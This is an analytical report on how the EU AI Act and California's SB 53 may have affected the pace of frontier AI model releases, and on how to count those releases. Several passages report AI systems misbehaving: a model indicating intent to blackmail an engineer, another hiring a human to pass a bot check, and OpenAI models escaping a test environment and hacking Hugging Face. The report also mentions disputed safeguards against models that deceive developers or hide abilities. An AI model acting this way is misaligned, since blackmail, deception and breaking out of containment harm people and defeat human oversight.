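# Frontier model release cadence before and after AI transparency laws took effect

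## What the two laws require when a model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Two transparency laws now apply to the companies that build these models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties, known as the GPAI obligations, on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Transparency laws require developers to publish or report information, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

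Critics expected SB 53 to cause a slowdown. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups. But he objected that it regulates how companies develop the technology, which "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", Tech Policy Press reported. Supporters replied that leading labs already did most of what the bill required and were still competing. In a letter that appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier".

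The release record looks like a simple test of who was right. Count the frontier models that came out before each law and after it, and see whether the pace dropped. The quantity to compare is release cadence, meaning how often developers release new frontier models, and one can state it as a rate (releases per year) or as gaps (days between releases). What the critics predicted, though, was regulatory drag: the share of releases, or the time, lost because of a law, measured against what would have happened without it. That imagined record, in which the law never existed, is the counterfactual. If developers would have released 20 frontier models in a year, and under the law they released 18, then

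drag = (20 − 18) / 20 = 10%.

We can count the 18 releases but not the 20 that would have happened without the laws, so a before-and-after comparison uses an earlier year's count in place of the 20. Most of the difficulty comes from that substitution. How much we should expect the laws to slow releases depends on what developers must do on or before release day.

### SB 53: a public report by launch day

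The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). This total, called training compute, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the total for a new version built on an older model includes the older model's compute. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

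The transparency report is the requirement that most directly affects release timing. A frontier developer must publish it on its website before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report must include a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving expert-level help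 with weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or escape from human control.

Labs commonly publish a system card with each model, a technical and safety description of what the model can do and how they tested it. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the statute, so labs don't need to create a new kind of document.

Two of the statute's terms affect how releases are counted. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, but giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. External testing can therefore go on for weeks before a report is due. The statute does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, which gives developers considerable discretion.

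The second main duty, which applies only to large developers, is to write, publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards, secure unreleased models, use outside assessors, and review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Because developers must follow the framework, the state can enforce what they say in it about their own conduct.

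Other duties have separate deadlines and do not affect the launch date. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must review their frameworks once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

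SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for them, and they apply only to large frontier developers. In a joint letter to the Assembly committee, three trade groups called the amount excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the penalties relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine of that size would be very unlikely to persuade a company to delay a flagship model for a week, so if SB 53 does cause delay, the reason is more likely to be reputation, cautious lawyers, or a wish to comply.

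### The EU rules and the Code of Practice

European law imposes two sets of duties. The first, in the European Commission's *Article 53* (consolidated text as of July 2026), applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow an official template, which includes a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that use the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

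The second layer of duties applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be subject to the stricter European duties but fall outside SB 53. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates running to hundreds within a few years.

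*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a model above the threshold to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that providers must notify the Commission of such models. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets a deadline in days before launch.

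The dates are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in final form in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show other adequate means of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the lighter administrative burden on signatories as part of a strong incentive to join. Meta declined to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said he shared other businesses' concern that the Code's over-reach would "throttle" frontier models in Europe (Kroet, 2025).

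A company that signs adopts a safety and security framework and confirms it at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. It also completes a full assessment of systemic risks before the model goes on the market. It then writes a Model Report, which sets out the assessment and the reasons for going ahead, and gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, access to the report by the time the model goes on the market.

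A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The extension does not apply to the risk assessment itself.

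If a company deliberately changes an existing model in a way that materially undermines the model's earlier safety justification, it must finish a new assessment and an updated report before putting the changed version on the market. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders usually cannot tell when, or whether, a company has submitted a European report. California's SB 53 requires transparency reports to be public, and anyone can look them up on launch day.

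### How disclosure could hold up a launch

A large developer must have its report ready when it releases a model, so finishing the report late delays the release. For California, the report mostly summarises work the safety team has already done. The Model Report is much more demanding. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a comparison of risks with and without safeguards, and a description of how the company decided to proceed.

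Legal review of the report under SB 53 may take longer than the short list of required contents suggests. A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is liable to the penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A careful company will want someone to check both its statements and its redactions.

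Extra testing could take longer than either. SB 53 prescribes no particular tests, and a large developer reports on the assessments its own framework calls for. The Code is more demanding. It requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm would be, and an explanation if no independent evaluator took part. Companies may reuse earlier assessments that still apply. These requirements add time only if a developer's routine doesn't already cover them, because it then has to fill the gaps before launch.

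Finally, the model may fail its tests. If a company's framework commits it not to deploy a model above some danger threshold until certain safeguards are in place, and the tests put the new model above that threshold, deploying it without those safeguards would breach SB 53's duty to follow the framework. Under the Code, a signatory proceeds only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This is the only route that could stop a release altogether. It is also the hardest to attribute to the laws, because the company wrote the threshold itself and might well have held the model back under a voluntary policy with the same wording.

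Neither law requires an official to approve a model before release. No Californian agency reviews a transparency report before launch, and the AI Office may receive a Model Report on the day the model goes on sale, too late to rule on it first. The nearest thing to a waiting period is the two-week rule for frameworks, but the company controls when the two weeks start, because a framework counts as "confirmed" once it has passed the company's own governance procedures. On a natural reading, a framework already in place will also serve for the next model. The only judgement the AI Office makes around launch day is whether the company is acting in good faith, and a favourable one lets the company release sooner than its paperwork would otherwise allow. Google complained of "steps that slow approvals" in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, but the Code does not require signatories to wait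 for a regulator's approval. The Commission's stronger powers, which include recalling a model, apply after release.

SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach". By September 2025, legislators had also dropped its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

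A legal requirement may delay releases while barely changing how many there are each year. Suppose a developer ships a model every 60 days until new paperwork adds 10 days to each launch. If other teams carry on with the next model in the meantime, the first release under the law and every later one come 10 days behind the original schedule. The gaps between releases are then 60, 70, 60 and 60 days, and the annual rate barely changes. If the same people must finish the paperwork before starting on the next model, every gap grows to 70 days and the rate falls from about 6.1 releases a year to 5.2, a 14% drop. The same legal duty can therefore affect the release rate differently depending on how the company organises its work, which outsiders seldom know.

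Worldwide first release dates can also hide a delay that affects only Europe. The European duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market, and both Kaplan and Google spoke of harm to Europe in particular. If a developer launched on schedule in the United States and a month later in the EU, a list of first release dates would not show the delay.

### What the labs published before they had to

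The largest labs had been doing much of this voluntarily. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing extreme risks, since 2023, and it releases a detailed system card with each new model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major AI company to detail its plans. Anthropic described much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

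To explain why frontier models might need regulation, the Assembly committee's staff cited two episodes that companies had already disclosed without SB 53 to compel them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to hire a human to solve a test meant to block bots, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4 reported that the model had indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer in an experiment.

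Practice was uneven, however. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The committee found that model cards varied widely in detail and depth. A lab that used to release a model some weeks before its documentation would now have to change the order. A lab that already published a full system card on launch day would have much less to change, plausibly some days of drafting and legal review for each model.

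The two laws' requirements overlap. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. A company that had prepared for Europe in August 2025 therefore already had much of its Californian framework by January, and complying with the second law should take it less work than complying with the first.

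All this suggests a small effect on the large labs, which would be hard to detect in a short record of releases. But the labs' past practice doesn't show what they would have done without the law. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, labs with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that is right, some labs would by now have been releasing models with less documentation and testing, and perhaps sooner. The law would then be delaying releases even if they came at the same pace as before.

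## Choosing the date that separates before from after

The two laws have several dates that could separate "before" from "after". Each date puts different releases in the "before" group, and choosing it requires a different assumption about what makes developers change their plans.

The European rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 1 August 2024 for the Act's entry into force, 2 August 2025 for the GPAI obligations and 2 August 2026 for their enforcement. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The third transparency law is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March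 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, gives the same effective date.

| Date | Event | What a comparison at this date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Developers adjusted once the rules were certain to come |
| July 2025 | Commission publishes the final Code of Practice | Developers adjusted once they could read the detailed requirements |
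| 2 August 2025 | GPAI obligations apply to new models | The duty itself changed behaviour, even without fines |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | Developers began preparing when the bill became law |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | The duty, with penalties behind it, changed behaviour |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers over models | Developers respond to fines and orders |
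| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | No "after" period exists yet |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for older models | No "after" period exists yet, and the deadline concerns models already released |

Signature and publication dates are the right ones for measuring anticipation, which is when people change their behaviour before a law applies because they know it is coming. Ignoring anticipation can make a slowdown look smaller than it is. Suppose developers would release 20 models a year with no law, but slow to a rate of 18 a year as soon as the governor signs one, six months before it applies. The year before the law applies then has 19 releases, 10 in the first half and 9 in the second, and the year after has 18. Comparing the two years shows a drop of about 5%, but the law actually reduced the rate by 10%, from 20 to 18.

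Splitting the data at the date a law begins to apply measures the effect of the duty itself, while splitting it at the date enforcement begins measures the effect of the threat of punishment. The two dates coincide in California but are a year apart in Europe, where the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025).

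Developers had to follow the European rules before California's law, but they couldn't be penalized under the European rules until seven months after California's law took effect in January 2026. For a developer that cares only about penalties, California's law therefore came first.

The choice of date also determines how much evidence there is for the period after. By early December 2026, about 16 months had passed since the GPAI obligations began to apply, 11 since SB 53 took effect, and only four since the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The dates when the rules began to apply are therefore the best main dividing lines, and the other dates can serve as checks.

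### Two laws, five months apart

To measure the European effect alone, an analyst would have to rely on releases in the 152 days between 2 August 2025 and 1 January 2026, and there are too few of them. At 20 releases a year, the expected number for that period is about 8.3. If the EU rules cut the rate by 10%, it falls to 7.5. Chance alone would typically move the count by about three in either direction, so a difference of less than one release would be too small to detect.

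The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Changes in release cadence between those dates can't be attributed to the EU law alone. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and labs could have started preparing for it then or earlier. Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect.

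Comparing 2025 with 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of California's law either. Suppose the EU rules cut releases by 10% from August 2025 and SB 53 had no effect. Starting from the same rate of 20 a year, there would be about 19.2 releases in 2025 and 18 in 2026. The EU rules alone would produce a 6% fall across the date when SB 53 took effect.

It is cleaner to measure the two laws together. The "before" period ends by the summer of 2025, the "after" period starts in January 2026, and the calculation excludes the five months between them. This method can't separate the effects of the two laws, but it avoids attributing one law's effect to the other. The result still includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods.

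### Did developers rush to beat the deadline?

Anticipation can also speed releases up. A developer that put a model on the market by 1 August 2025 had two extra years to comply with the European rules for that model. SB 53 has no such transition period, but a model already available on 31 December 2025 would need no transparency report until its developer substantially modified it.

If developers brought releases forward to before the date, a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the slowdown. Suppose they planned 10 releases for the six months before the date and 10 for the six months after, then brought two of the later ones forward. The counts would be 12 and 8, which looks like a fall of one third, even though developers released every planned model and none were late.

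If developers moved releases ahead of the date a law took effect, launches should be bunched just before that date and scarce just after it. Counting the releases in the six weeks on either side of each date can reveal this pattern. For the European date, the windows run from 21 June to 1 August 2025 and from 2 August to 12 September 2025. For California, they run from 20 November to 31 December 2025 and from 1 January to 11 February 2026.

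If the date made no difference and releases came at a steady rate, each release in the 12 weeks would be equally likely to fall before or after it. With ten releases, the chance that nine or more would come before the date is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The chance of eight or more is about 5.5%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for treating a result as more than luck. With five releases, all five would have to come early to meet that standard (a 3% chance), and with four releases, even all four coming early would not meet it (6%). The test can therefore detect a large rush of releases before the date, but it would miss one or two launches that moved by two weeks.

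Another problem with the January windows is that one of them contains the end-of-year holidays. A company might well rush a launch in mid-December, or delay it until staff return, for reasons unrelated to SB 53. Release dates from the same weeks in earlier years, when no law was about to take effect, would show how much of any bunching is seasonal.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) dates the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, to July 2025 and the card for GPT-5 to August 2025. ChatGPT agent therefore falls before the European date and GPT-5 after it, unless GPT-5 came out on 1 August. The card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is from November 2025, but the window around the Californian date opens on 20 November, so the month alone is not enough to tell whether that release falls inside it. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex appeared on 5 February 2026, 35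 days after SB 53 took effect.

This record shows no rush to release before 2 August, but it is far too small to rule one out. Even if both summer releases had come before that date, that would happen by chance one time in four. Properly testing whether the industry as a whole bunched its releases would also require exact launch dates from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the other frontier developers.

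GPT-5 is still a useful case. It was OpenAI's flagship, and a company determined to avoid the European duties would have had a strong reason to release it by the end of July. Perhaps the model wasn't ready, but more likely the benefit was too small to justify changing the launch date. An earlier release would have postponed the duties by two years for GPT-5 alone, and its successor would still have had to meet them in full. A frontier model can be out of date long before two years pass, and the Commission had no power to fine anyone for another year.

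Until someone completes the count, it is safest to run the main comparison twice, once with every release and once without the six weeks on each side of the date. If the apparent slowdown disappears in the second comparison, launches shifted around the date may have caused it.

### Did the laws affect what developers did?

A law can slow releases only if companies change something because of it. The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned whether a company had followed its own rules.

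OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. It did so as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

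The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's safety framework binding. According to Midas, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI released the model without them.

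OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute measures and the judgement of its own experts. Midas answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

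The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune returned to the dispute in July, after two other OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reported no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, argued that the hack clearly demonstrated long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair for the newer models, but the hack doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

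Who was right matters less for release cadence, because OpenAI's framework did not postpone the launch on either account. If Midas was right, SB 53 failed to delay the model until the safeguards were in place, and if OpenAI was right, the framework required no extra safeguards. The company may have spent some days on drafting and legal review, which outsiders cannot see.

Midas has since made a similar complaint about later models. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the requirements of laws such as SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again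 said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to Midas, does not cover loss of control.

If the allegation is correct, OpenAI left out a required step and kept releasing models. An unchanged release pace could therefore mean either that complying takes little time or that companies are not fully complying, and release dates alone are not enough to tell which.

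OpenAI's lobbying is weak evidence of how burdensome it finds SB 53. The company opposed the law in 2025, but by August 2026 it was arguing that the law should go further, Fortune (2026) reported. A developer would be unlikely to ask for more duties if the existing ones seriously slowed it down, unless it expected the new ones to hurt its competitors more. One expert told Fortune that new requirements might protect OpenAI's lead.

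California eventually sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reported the suit on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of putting "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. These allegations concern how OpenAI tested experimental models more than when it released finished ones. Still, the state describes OpenAI as moving too fast nearly a year after SB 53 took effect.

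Europe's AI Office took a gentler approach in the first year. It received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It planned to keep trying these talks first after August 2026, and to use its new powers where talking was not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described the first-year approach as very cooperative.

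Despite having a year to comply, many labs had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The summary is due with each new model and is among the easier duties for outsiders to check. Labs that skipped it evidently didn't delay a launch to write one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler wrote. That week, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the office was using the powers for the first time. Some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received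 questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request faces a second one, and then a possible fine.

Answering these questions takes staff time, but a company can do it while the next launch goes ahead. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, require safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model, but its capacity to do so is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, a figure from the trade press. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

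The start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 is also a poor dividing date because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two weeks earlier. If frontier releases slowed that autumn, companies might have been responding to the threat of European fines or checking whether their own models could escape.

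## Deciding what counts as a frontier release

Developers have released hundreds of models since 2023, so anyone comparing two periods must first choose which models to count. Published counts cover roughly the same years but differ on how much the pace rose, and one does not show a rise.

### Four published counts

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the gaps between releases of flagship models, the top models in each lab's range. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is an automatically generated report based on a tracker that follows ten labs. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major releases to test a claim that only OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up.

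| Count | Labs | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Flagship text and reasoning models; a family launched on one day counts once | 67 releases from March 2023 to mid-July 2026; average gaps of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 |
| Keenable | Ten, among them OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek | Public language models, but no fine-tuned variants and no image, audio or video models | 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 by 31 July 2026 |
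| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek | Flagships and major version changes, but no minor updates | 44 releases from early 2023 to June 2026 |

The fourth count comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which reported median gaps of 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, Segreto's average gap halved while ARK's median grew by about a quarter. The GPAI obligations began to apply in August 2025, so a reader might suspect from ARK's figures, but not from Segreto's, that the law had slowed developers that year.

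The counts also differ on how much the pace of releases increased in 2026. Keenable lists 55 releases in seven months, a pace of about 94 a year and 12% more than in 2025. Segreto lists 23 by mid-July, a pace of about 43 a year and 78% more than the 24 in 2025.

SwiftAlerts and Segreto disagree even about Google. According to SwiftAlerts, Google's release pace was nearly flat through 2025, and then the company "sprinted" in the second quarter of 2026. Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026.

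### More labs, shorter gaps

Adding labs to a count shortens the gaps between releases even if no lab speeds up. If each of *n* labs releases a model every *g* days, the average gap in the combined list is *g/n*. Five labs with 60-day cycles therefore average one release every 12 days. If a law then lengthens each cycle to 66 days but two more labs join the list, the average gap falls to 9.4 days, and releases appear to speed up although every lab has slowed down.

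Segreto attributed most of the industry-wide acceleration to this composition effect. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, shows the size of the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic together released 14 flagships in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more, which brings the average gap down to about six days.

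Individual labs also sped up. Segreto put OpenAI's average gap between releases at 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's at 116, 55 and 29. These figures are much more useful than the combined ones for judging the laws, because they track the same company over time.

A before-and-after comparison should use the same labs in both periods, but there is no settled list of frontier labs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a study of share prices around model releases, places Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its frontier group and xAI in the other group. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), a study of bond yields around 47 releases, includes xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Both papers contain dated release calendars that are useful for checking other lists.

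### Flagships or every model

The widest count includes every variant a lab sells. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 470 models and shows 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days, or about 65 a year. SwiftAlerts put OpenAI's rate at five major releases a year. The tracker's figure is about thirteen times as high, mainly because it includes smaller, faster and specialised versions. A lab can add or drop such versions for commercial reasons without changing how often it improves its best model.

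Counting only flagships avoids that problem but requires a judgement about which model is the flagship. Anthropic's top line used to be Opus. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5, which it said was more capable than any model it had made generally available. Opus 5 followed in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called Opus the "once-flagship" line, but reported that Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at many tasks and cheaper to run. An analyst could reasonably count Opus 5 as a flagship or leave it out.

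*Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart published on the forum LessWrong, classifies models as new or as updates mainly by how developers describe and market them. This test is practical because anyone can read the announcement, but marketing can change while the pace of development stays the same.

### Families launched together or in stages

Labs often release a large model alongside smaller models from the same family. Segreto counted a family launched on one day as a single release, which works as long as labs keep launching each family on the same day.

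Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, which counts as one release under Segreto's rule. It released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as the second model in the Claude 5.5 family, followed on September 28, and Haiku 5.5 came out in October. These count as three releases under the same rule.

Google also staggered the release of Gemini 4. The first model in the family, Argon, came out on 13 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Under a same-day rule, these count as four releases in just over five weeks. Counting each family once, when its top model arrives, prevents staggered launches from looking like faster development.

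### Previews and finished versions

A model can have several release dates. Google's developer changelog (2026) lists an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, a paid preview on 4 April, revised previews in May and June, and a stable version on 17 June. Gemini 3 Pro never had a stable version. Google launched it as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down in March 2026, after releasing a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

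These dates can reverse the result of a comparison. The table below counts Google's new version numbers in the year before the GPAI obligations applied and in the year after. Pro was Google's top tier throughout this period, and Flash was its faster, cheaper one.

| Rule | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro models, dated by their stable version | 1 | 0 |
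| Pro models, dated by first public access | 2 | 2 |
| Pro and Flash models, dated by first public access | 4 | 5 |

Depending on the rule for what counts as a frontier release, Google stopped releasing flagships, kept the same pace or released 25% more models. All three results come from the same changelog, and the counts are very small.

The same question arises with OpenAI's o1. Borri and colleagues list o1-preview, dated 12 September 2024, while Björkegren lists the full o1, dated 5 December. The research group Epoch AI dates o1 to 17 December. Each list has one entry for o1, but the dates differ by up to about three months.

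The first public preview is the better date for studying these laws, because a preview that any customer can use for ordinary work seems to count as deployment under SB 53, whatever the company calls it.

### Limited access

Some models go to selected organisations before everyone else, which gives them two possible release dates. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would have it first, with paying ChatGPT customers following "in the coming days". The two dates are further apart for GPT-5.6, which had a preview in June and a general launch on 9 July.

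Some models are never released to the public. Verdict reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 for ordinary customers, it restricted a variant, Claude Mythos 5, to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers.

A limited launch may count as deployment under SB 53 if the selected organisations are using the model and not mainly evaluating it. The transparency report would then be due before the public launch. The date of general access is still more practical for counting releases, because labs announce it clearly but do not always announce when selected partners gained access. Where a limited launch came first, the analyst should record both dates and check whether the choice of date moves the release into a different period.

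### Smaller steps between version numbers

Labs used to save improvements for a large launch. Segreto attributed part of the recent acceleration to a switch to smaller, more frequent updates, and noted that a lab can make that switch only once. SwiftAlerts excluded minor updates to avoid "rewarding version-number inflation", where version numbers rise faster than the models improve.

But a small change in version number can matter a great deal. The programmer Simon Willison described GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements, as new models usually are. He still treated them as a turning point in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), because with them coding agents became reliable enough for daily use. SwiftAlerts' list includes GPT-5.5 and runs up to Opus 4.8, so SwiftAlerts also had to decide which decimal releases counted as major.

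The laws could affect version numbers. A developer that must write a report for each new model has a reason to combine two small updates into one larger release. The count would then fall even though customers received the same improvements, some of them later. The developer might instead use the discretion SB 53 allows to present an update as too minor to need a new report. A count based on version numbers can't distinguish either response from a change in the pace of development.

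### The legal thresholds

An analyst could avoid these judgements by counting only models above the European or the Californian compute threshold, but leading developers seldom publish their training compute, and none of the four counts uses it.

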